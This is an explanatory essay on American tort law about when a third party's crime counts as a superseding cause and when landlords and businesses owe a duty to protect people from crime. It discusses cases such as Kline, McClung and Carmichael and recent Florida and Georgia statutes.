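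On Watson's facts, the railroad remains liable under both the old premise and the Restatement if Duerr was lighting a cigar. If he meant to cause the explosion, the old premise automatically frees the railroad from liability, but under the Restatement the result depends on which of the railroad's acts was negligent. Bad track is dangerous because trains derail and their cargo may catch fire. It would be a stretch to say it is also dangerous because it gives arsonists an opportunity, so if the track was the railroad's only negligence, the railroad would probably still escape liability.

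The railroad's conduct in the four hours after the derailment is harder to judge. By then the railroad knew that explosive vapor was spreading through a residential street and that spectators had gathered. A jury might think that a reasonable crew would have worried that someone would light the vapor on purpose. The case against the railroad would be stronger if a guard had heard Duerr's threat and done nothing. But Settle described the evidence of negligence after the derailment as "very slight," and even under the Restatement the railroad would have had a good chance of winning.

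One could also describe the risk as an explosion of leaking gasoline, which would make Duerr's motive a detail of how it happened. Section 34 of the Third Restatement leaves more room for that argument than the Second Restatement does. According to Palmer, the Second Restatement normally ignores how a foreseeable harm occurs, but how it occurs matters greatly when someone causes the harm intentionally.

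### Stolen vehicles

Car thieves are hard to place in this scheme because they intend to steal the car but seldom intend to hit anyone. In *Hartford Ins. Co. v. Manor Inn* (1994), the case of the motel van with the keys left in it, the Court of Appeals of Maryland considered the theft and the driving separately. As Raker recounts, it held that the motel's negligence was a proximate cause of the theft but not of the collision. It was not clear that a thief would drive negligently, and even less clear that the thief would injure this particular motorist.

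That reasoning is hard to reconcile with section 449. Someone who leaves the keys in a van risks the owner's loss of it, but endangers other people on the road only because a thief may drive it badly. If bad driving by a thief is too extraordinary to count, leaving the keys was not careless toward those people. It also should not matter that nobody could have predicted which motorist the thief would hit, since that is true of most road accidents.

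In the Connecticut case, which also involved keys, Johnley Sainval parked his taxi at a housing complex in a high-crime part of Norwalk on December 3, 2009, and went inside, leaving the key in the ignition. Two teenagers who had been drinking and smoking marijuana took the taxi for a joyride. In Stamford, the teenager driving nodded off and hit the car in front. Trying to get away, he drove onto the sidewalk and struck a fire hydrant and then Brenda Snell. Her medical bills had reached millions of dollars by the time of trial.

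The jury found that Sainval was negligent, that a theft and an injury-causing accident were both foreseeable, and that his negligence was a proximate cause of Snell's injuries. But it also found that the accident was outside the scope of the risk he had created, so he and the taxi company owed nothing.

Snell argued on appeal that only an act intended to cause harm can supersede, relying on the wording of section 442B. There was no evidence that the teenagers had meant to hit her. The Connecticut Supreme Court disagreed and held that criminally reckless conduct can also supersede. In *Barry*, it had dropped the doctrine for later negligence because juries could divide the fault. But Connecticut's statute does not allow juries to divide fault between negligent and reckless parties, so the court kept the doctrine for cases like Snell's, where a slightly negligent defendant might otherwise have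 to pay all the damages.

Snell still won a new trial, because the jury's last two findings contradicted each other. Section 440 of the Second Restatement would have allowed both, but in Connecticut a superseding cause means that the defendant's negligence was not a proximate cause, so the jury could not find both.

The court's point about dividing fault explains why the doctrine survives, but it does not help a new jury decide whether the sidewalk collision was within the risk. Snell seems to have the better argument on that question. A thief has more reason than most drivers to flee after a minor crash, so a reckless escape is part of the danger car theft poses to pedestrians. The plaintiff's argument was much weaker in an earlier Connecticut case, *Burns v. Gleason Plant Security*, where the thief had driven elsewhere, gotten out of the car, robbed a store and assaulted someone. The assault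 had nothing to do with the danger of a badly driven car, and the court held that it was not a foreseeable result of leaving the keys.

### Fertilizer, guns and a phone app

Manufacturers are usually less directly connected to the crime. In *Gaines-Tabb v. ICI Explosives* (1998), victims of the Oklahoma City bombing sued companies connected with the ammonium nitrate in the bomb. They alleged that ICI had let explosive-grade material be distributed as ordinary fertilizer, and that the bombers had bought it from a farm cooperative in Kansas. The federal appeals court for the Tenth Circuit upheld the dismissal of the suit. Applying Oklahoma law and drawing on section 448, it held that the bombing was a supervening cause (another name for a superseding cause) because the companies could not have foreseen it. The court thought that few people could obtain the right ingredients and turn them into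 a working bomb.

The result is easy to defend for ordinary fertilizer, which farmers need in bulk for an obvious lawful use. The allegation about explosive-grade material made the case closer. If one reason to keep that grade away from ordinary buyers is that it makes better bombs, then a bombing is one of the hazards of mislabeling it. Such bombings are rare, which still counts against the plaintiffs, but their rarity bears on how careful a seller needs to be as well as on whether the crime is a superseding cause.

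Shootings are not rare, but in 2005 Congress gave gun makers broad protection from suits over criminal misuse of their products. In *Smith & Wesson v. Estados Unidos Mexicanos* (2025), the U.S. Supreme Court held that this law barred Mexico's suit against American manufacturers because Mexico had not plausibly alleged that they aided and abetted illegal gun sales. The Court did not decide whether the manufacturers' conduct had proximately caused cartel violence.

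A product may also encourage the crime. Abrams describes a Georgia suit over Snapchat's "Speed Filter," which let users display their speed on a photo or video. Christal McGee was using it while driving at 107 miles per hour when she crashed into Wentworth Maynard's car and severely injured him. The trial court dismissed Maynard's claim, partly because it found that McGee's criminal driving had broken the causal chain. The Georgia Supreme Court reversed. One dissenting judge thought the criminal nature of the speeding deserved some weight. But if the filter was badly designed, the flaw was that it tempted people to speed, so section 449 would give the crime little weight.

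### Is it a wrong to make someone else's wrong possible?

Under section 19 of the Third Restatement, conduct can be careless because it foreseeably combines with, or permits, someone else's misconduct, as when a person hands car keys to a drunk. Few people would disagree with that, but in *Intervening Wrongdoing in Tort* (2009), Goldberg and Zipursky object to the section's effect when combined with two others. Tort law traditionally imposes no general duty to stop third parties from hurting people. Section 37 limits that rule to defendants who did nothing to create the risk, and section 34 gives later wrongdoing no special effect. Goldberg and Zipursky argue that together the sections create a general duty not to unreasonably raise the risk that someone else will commit a wrong. They call a breach of this duty "negligent enabling," a phrase based on an essay by the law professor Robert Rabin.

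One paper gives the example of a woman who knows that her ex-boyfriend is violently jealous and sometimes visits a bar in their small town. She agrees to meet a date there, and the ex-boyfriend beats up the date. On the paper's reading of the Third Restatement, she could be liable to her date. An Iowa court had ruled for the defendant on similar facts without letting a jury decide.

Many other decisions point the same way. Most states that have considered the question do not hold someone who sells or gives away a car liable for negligent entrustment, even if the new owner is known to be a bad driver. Courts have also rejected claims against banks that financed bad drivers' cars and against cell phone makers whose customers drove while distracted. Before Congress intervened, the highest courts of New York and Illinois had ruled against shooting victims who sued gun makers. Most courts also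 refuse to hold a party host liable when an adult guest drives home drunk.

Where courts do allow a claim over someone else's wrong, Goldberg and Zipursky find narrower grounds. Two people may have acted together, as in a drag race. The defendant may have had a special duty to protect the victim or control the wrongdoer, as the landlord in *Kline* did. Or the defendant's conduct may have been dangerous even if nobody else did anything wrong. A speeding driver who leaves a wrecked car jutting into the road is liable when a second careless driver hits it and bounces into a pedestrian, because speeding endangers pedestrians anyway. The gasoline in Louisville also fits, since an innocent smoker could have set it off. Taken literally, their account might even make the railroad liable if someone lit the gasoline maliciously.

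Defenders of section 19 can point out that it provides only that such conduct *can* be careless. A jury must still find that the defendant behaved unreasonably, and meeting a date at a bar is not unreasonable. Goldberg and Zipursky anticipate this reply, noting that courts dismissed the cell phone cases on duty and proximate cause grounds, and that a jury could find a manufacturer careless for selling phones without hands-free kits.

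But Section 7(b) of the Third Restatement also allows judges to deny or limit a duty for a whole class of cases if they identify a principle or policy that justifies it, and the official comments use social hosts as an example. Most of the decisions that Goldberg and Zipursky cite could therefore come out the same way under the Restatement. The remaining difference is that the Restatement requires a judge to have a reason to exempt a defendant who increased the risk of someone else's wrong, while Goldberg and Zipursky's approach usually requires the plaintiff to have a reason to hold that defendant responsible.

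The starting point matters most in cases like Snell's. Goldberg and Zipursky's account of existing law is well supported. According to the Third Restatement's notes, which they cite, about twice as many states bar claims in the typical keys-in-the-car case as allow them. It is harder to explain under their framework why the other states allow these claims. Sainval was not acting together with the thieves and had no special relationship with them or with Snell, and his parked taxi endangered pedestrians only because someone might steal it. The closest basis the framework offers for holding him liable is the responsibility that comes with owning a dangerous thing, which Goldberg and Zipursky use to explain liability for lending a car to an incompetent driver. They would have to extend that responsibility to cover failing to take out the key.

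## When must a landlord or business protect people from crime?

A private person generally has no duty to protect someone else from a third person's crime. A landlord who merely fails to post a guard may have created no danger, unlike someone who leaves the key in a taxi and so creates an opportunity for a thief.

Most exceptions depend on a special relationship between the defendant and the victim. Section 40 of the Third Restatement requires people in such a relationship to take reasonable care over risks that arise within the relationship. It covers relationships including those between carriers and passengers, innkeepers and guests, businesses and people lawfully on their premises, schools and students, and landlords and tenants.

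Landlords acquired a duty to protect tenants from crime relatively late. Mostafa, in *The Implied Warranty of Habitability, Foreseeability, and Landlord Liability*, dates the change to 1970. In 1966, a New York court held that an attack on a tenant was an unforeseeable superseding cause, even though the landlord may have failed to fix a broken lock that the tenant had reported.

### The hallway at 1500 Massachusetts Avenue

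The turning point was *Kline v. 1500 Massachusetts Ave. Apartment Corp* (1970), decided by the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. When Sarah Kline moved into the 585-unit building in October 1959, a doorman stood at the main entrance around the clock and an employee at the lobby desk could see everyone who used the elevators. Two attendants watched the entrance beside the garage, and staff locked the 16th Street door after 9 p.m. Kline testified that the precautions at the main entrance had impressed her.

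By mid-1966 the doorman was gone and the lobby desk was often empty. The garage entrance was generally unguarded, and the 16th Street door often stayed unlocked all night. Crime in the building was rising, and Kline had asked the landlord's agent why nobody was securing it. In September, two men attacked another tenant, Leona Sullivan, in a hallway. On November 17, shortly after 10 p.m., someone assaulted, robbed and seriously injured Kline just outside her apartment.

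The trial judge, sitting without a jury, held that the landlord had no duty to protect tenants from crime. Judge Wilkey, writing for the majority on appeal, disagreed for three reasons. The most practical was that only the landlord could guard the entrances and patrol the halls. Tenants could put better locks only on their own doors, and the city police did not patrol private hallways. Wilkey also found an implied promise in the lease to provide the protective measures within the landlord's reasonable capacity. Finally, he thought an apartment tenant resembled a guest at an inn more than the farm tenants for whom the old law of leases had developed, and innkeepers already had to protect guests from foreseeable attacks.

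The landlord had to take reasonable care in all the circumstances. The security in similar buildings is often good evidence of what that requires, but the trial judge had cut short Kline's attempts to present such evidence. Wilkey therefore used the landlord's own level of security in 1959 as the standard. The landlord could change its methods, for instance by replacing some staff with an intercom and automatic latch, but it had to maintain the same relative degree of security. Wilkey found that it plainly had not, and sent the case back only for the trial judge to set damages.

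### Possible crimes and probable crimes

The landlord had relied on the New Jersey Supreme Court's decision in *Goldberg v. Housing Auth. of City of Newark* (1962). On the afternoon of December 24, 1957, two men beat and robbed a milkman, Harry Goldberg, in an elevator at a Newark public housing project. The project employed special policemen from 4 p.m. to 8 a.m. but none during the day, although its manager had recommended hiring one. A jury awarded Goldberg $6,000, and the court overturned the award 4–3.

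Chief Justice Weintraub reasoned that "[e]veryone can foresee the commission of crime virtually anywhere and at any time." He concluded that if foreseeability alone created a duty, every shop and factory would need its own patrol. He also objected that an owner could not know in advance how much security would satisfy a jury, and that a jury could only guess whether another guard would have deterred an unknown robber. He added that the cost would fall on tenants, and most heavily on poor people in high-crime areas.

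Wilkey replied that Weintraub was using "foreseeable" to mean "possible." He thought it would be folly to make landlords pay for every possible crime, but further attacks at 1500 Massachusetts Avenue were probable and predictable. He answered the objection about cost by pointing out that poor security was already harming tenants through thefts, injuries and higher insurance premiums.

The first reply is convincing, but the second works better for Kline's building than for public housing, where tenants may not be able to afford better security even if it would save them money in the long run. Wilkey also didn't fully solve the problem of vagueness. The 1959 baseline gave this landlord a standard to meet, but it wouldn't help a landlord whose building had never had any security.

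New Jersey later changed course in *Trentacost v. Brussel* (1980). Its supreme court based a landlord's duty on the implied warranty of habitability, an unwritten promise that a rented home is fit to live in, and did not require proof that the landlord knew of any risk. Mostafa supports using the warranty but would also require foreseeability, because critics thought *Trentacost* came close to making landlords liable without fault.

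### The dissent in Kline

Judge MacKinnon, dissenting in *Kline*, disputed the evidence more than the idea of a duty. The majority had relied on twenty police reports from 1966. MacKinnon read all twenty and found that only one, about the attack on Sullivan, described an assault and robbery. Most of the others concerned thefts, and he thought secret thefts do not make violent attacks predictable. He also found no proof that the landlord knew about the attack on Sullivan.

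Kline's case was also weak on causation, because she had not ruled out an attack by another tenant or a lawful visitor. Businesses on her floor had customers who needed to get in. But Wilkey thought it unlikely that a customer would wait five hours after closing time to commit a robbery, and the trial judge had also regarded the attacker as an intruder.

MacKinnon also rejected the argument from the lease. He reasoned that Kline saw the security decline every day and stayed on from month to month, so she could hardly have expected the protection provided in 1959. He predicted that landlords would respond to the ruling by adding liability disclaimers to their leases, leaving tenants with less protection than before.

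The dissent is most persuasive in arguing that, even if Wilkey was right about the duty, the case needed a new trial. The trial judge had decided only that there was no duty, and had never considered whether the landlord had been careless or whether better security would have stopped the attack.

### What happens to the superseding cause argument

Wilkey listed the idea that a crime is a superseding cause among the traditional reasons for not imposing a duty on landlords, but the opinion did not return to that idea after recognizing the duty. Recognizing the duty left little room for the argument, because under section 449 of the Second Restatement, a robbery by an intruder does not excuse a landlord who negligently failed to keep intruders out.

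In *McClung v. Delta Square Limited Partnership* (1996), the defendants argued to the Tennessee Supreme Court that random crimes by strangers are superseding causes as a matter of law. Justice White rejected this argument and left the issue to a jury, because reasonable people could conclude that the lack of security had created a foreseeable risk to customers.

The superseding cause argument can still succeed in unusual cases. In the Georgia Supreme Court's *Georgia CVS Pharmacy, LLC v. Carmichael* (2023), Justice Bethel distinguished two uses of foreseeability. For duty, foreseeability concerns whether the owner had reason to anticipate crime on the premises in general, while for proximate cause it concerns whether the kind of harm that occurred was a foreseeable result of the owner's failure to take precautions. A landlord who should have kept robbers out could still contest liability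 if an intruder poisoned the building's water tank.

### Four tests for foreseeable crime

Recognizing a duty to protect people from crime greatly weakens the argument that the crime was a superseding cause, so much of the dispute is now about when that duty arises. In *Bass v. GOPAL, INC* (2011), the South Carolina Supreme Court described four approaches to that question.

Under the **imminent harm** test, an owner has a duty to protect people only if it knows or has reason to know that a crime is happening or about to happen. Tennessee adopted this test in *Cornpropst v. Sloan* (1975), after a man assaulted a woman in a shopping center's parking lot and nearly kidnapped her. She alleged earlier violence in the area, but the court found no duty because nothing about the attacker had revealed what he was going to do. The court abandoned the test in *McClung*, reasoning that a criminal who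 plans an attack in a parking lot will not reveal the plan to the store beforehand.

Under the **prior similar incidents** test, the plaintiff must show earlier crimes on or near the premises. Courts disagree about how similar those crimes must be. In *Taylor v. Hocker* (1981), an Illinois court held that property crimes had not put an owner on notice of assaults, whereas a New York court has accepted earlier crimes of a different type. The test gives owners some idea of when they must protect people, but it always bars the first victim's claim, however dangerous the place was.

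Under the **totality of the circumstances** test, courts consider earlier crimes along with everything else that bears on the risk, such as the location and layout of the property. Georgia uses this test. In *Carmichael*, a robber shot James Carmichael in a CVS parking lot. According to the Network for Public Health Law's *CVS Pharmacy, LLC v. Carmichael*, employees testified that the lot was poorly lit and felt unsafe, and that they had repeatedly asked the corporate office for guards. They had also reported at least three violent crimes in the previous two years. The jury awarded $42.75 million, and the Georgia Supreme Court upheld the judgment.

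Some courts fear that the totality test will make businesses responsible for crime in their neighborhoods or drive them out of poor areas. But plaintiffs can still lose under it. The Ohio Court of Appeals (2024) applied it to the fatal shooting of a customer at a convenience store and ruled for the owner.

Under the **balancing** approach, a court weighs how likely and how serious the crime is against the burden of preventing it. The Tennessee Supreme Court adopted this approach in *McClung*. In September 1990, a fugitive abducted Dorothy McClung at gunpoint from a Wal-Mart parking lot in Memphis around noon. He later raped her and forced her into the trunk of her car, where she suffocated. Police records listed about 164 incidents on or near the lot in the previous seventeen months, including ten robberies and an attempted kidnapping on an adjacent lot. The court held that this was enough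 evidence of foreseeability, but that the trial court still had to consider the burden of providing security. The defendants said security was too expensive, although a trade article had reported that new security measures at Wal-Mart stores worked well and saved money.

The cost of precautions can defeat a claim, as it did in *Bass*. A robber shot Gerald Bass outside his motel room in South Carolina. Bass had no evidence of earlier crimes at the motel, but a commercial forecast put the risk of crimes against people there at 3.5 times the national average. Chief Justice Toal accepted this as some evidence of foreseeability. Bass still lost, because his expert conceded that if this was the first incident, the motel had too little information to justify spending heavily on cameras or guards.

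An Indiana court has objected that balancing confuses duty with breach, since the jury normally decides whether a precaution was worth its cost. White's opinion supports this objection, because it describes duty as a question of law for the court but later leaves both duty and breach to the jury.

Applied to Kline's building, the tests would probably give these results:

| Test | Most important evidence | Likely result |
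|---|---|---|
| Imminent harm | Nothing warned the landlord that this attack was about to happen | No duty |
| Prior similar incidents | The attack on Sullivan, and in some courts the thefts | Probably a duty, if the landlord knew or should have known of the relevant crimes |
| Totality of the circumstances | Those crimes, the unguarded entrances, the busy streets and Kline's complaint | A duty |
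| Balancing | The same evidence, weighed against the cost of each precaution | A duty to lock the doors, but perhaps not to employ a doorman around the clock |

The last result could still leave Kline without compensation. Locking the 16th Street door at night costs almost nothing, and the landlord used to do it. But if that was all the landlord had to do, Kline would need to show that her attacker came in through that door, and Wilkey did not say which entrance the attacker used.

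### New Hampshire's refusal

New Hampshire has declined to follow *Kline*. CALI's *Duty As a Function of Foreseeability (Socratic Script)*, part of a teaching text, reprints *Walls v. Oxford Management Co.* (1993). In December 1988, a man sexually assaulted Deanna Walls in her car at a 412-unit apartment complex in Nashua, where she lived with her mother. In the previous two years, the complex had had eleven car thefts, three attempted car thefts and thirty-one incidents of mischief or theft, but no reported attacks on people. Walls sued in federal court, and the state's supreme court considered whether state law required landlords to provide security.

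The court held that landlords have no general duty to protect tenants from crime. Neither the landlord-tenant relationship nor a clearly foreseeable crime creates one. But the court recognized two exceptions. A landlord may be liable for a known physical defect, such as a broken lock, that foreseeably increases the risk of an attack. And a landlord who undertakes to provide security, by contract or voluntarily, must do so with reasonable care.

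Kline might have won under the second exception in *Walls*. Her landlord had provided security and then cut it back while crime was rising, and the New Hampshire court noted that other courts had held landlords liable for removing security despite a foreseeable threat. The landlord could answer, as MacKinnon did, that Kline knew about the cuts. But the two courts would clearly disagree about a landlord who had never hired a guard and whose locks all worked. Under *Walls*, that landlord would have no duty to protect tenants from crime, however many robberies there had been in the halls, but most of Wilkey's reasoning would still support one.

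### A duty does not prove causation

Even where a duty exists, the plaintiff must prove that the lack of a precaution caused the injury. That link was disputed in the Colorado Supreme Court case *Garcia v. Colorado Cab Company, LLC* (2023). Near midnight on St. Patrick's Day in 2014, a drunken passenger, Curt Glinton, began punching his cab driver, Ali Yusuf, in an argument over a $6.50 fare. Jose Garcia heard Yusuf's cry for help and told Glinton to stop. Glinton assaulted Garcia, took the cab, ran him over and dragged him into a parking lot, then reversed into him. The episode lasted about seven minutes.

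Garcia argued that the company should have installed cameras and a partition between the front and back seats. In 2020, the state's supreme court held that the company's duty to protect its driver extended to a rescuer. On remand, the intermediate appeals court divided the episode into three crimes: the attack on Yusuf, the theft of the cab and its use as a weapon. It held that the last two were superseding causes as a matter of law, so the company was not liable for the injuries they caused.

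The supreme court reversed. Justice Hood thought a jury could reasonably regard the episode as a single assault that escalated. The company's safety manual warned drivers about irate and homicidal passengers, and its general manager had acknowledged that someone who seized a cab could injure or kill pedestrians. The company did not have to foresee exactly what Glinton would do. The court reinstated the jury's verdict, which set damages at $1,605,000 and assigned 45% of the fault to the company and 55% to Glinton.

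Hood did not make the company liable for everything that happens during a rescue. Someone who carelessly starts a house fire is generally not liable when lightning injures a person trying to put it out. Factual cause was not at issue in the appeal. Factual cause is often easier to prove when the missing precaution is a partition or lock, which physically blocks an attacker, than when it is a guard or camera, which may only discourage one. Weintraub's concern about guesswork is strongest when the precaution could have worked only by deterrence.

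### Florida and Georgia change the rules

Legislatures in Florida and Georgia have since given property owners more protection. Florida's 2023 act created a presumption against liability for owners of residential properties with at least five units when outsiders commit crimes there. To qualify, an owner must substantially implement listed security measures, including cameras at entrances and exits, lighting in parking lots and walkways, one-inch deadbolts on apartment doors and locks on windows. The act also gave owners until January 1, 2025, to obtain a security assessment and train their employees.

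The list largely addresses Weintraub's complaint that owners cannot know how much security is enough. But it does not include a doorman or a guard, so a landlord like Kline's might gain the presumption without replacing the staff it had cut. The act did not define foreseeable crime, and The Florida Bar has described a "stark divergence" among the state's courts on that point. A separate provision, which also covers commercial property, requires juries to consider the fault of everyone who contributed to the injury, including the criminal.

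Georgia's 2025 act went further and replaced the broad test in *Carmichael* for later injuries. A customer must generally show that the owner had a particular kind of warning, such as notice of an imminent crime or knowledge of substantially similar crimes on the premises. They must also show that the attacker exploited a specific, known physical condition that made crime substantially more likely there than in the surrounding area. This combines parts of the two narrowest foreseeability tests with something like New Hampshire's exception for physical defects. Poor lighting in a parking lot might count as a physical condition, but it would be harder to argue that a missing doorman does.

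The Georgia act also presumes that a jury has divided fault unreasonably if it assigns less to the criminals than to the owners and others responsible for security. The jury in *Carmichael* had put 95% of the fault on CVS, 5% on Carmichael and none on the gunman. Under the new presumption, a similar verdict would be hard to defend, and an owner could avoid much of the damages without a finding that the crime was a superseding cause.
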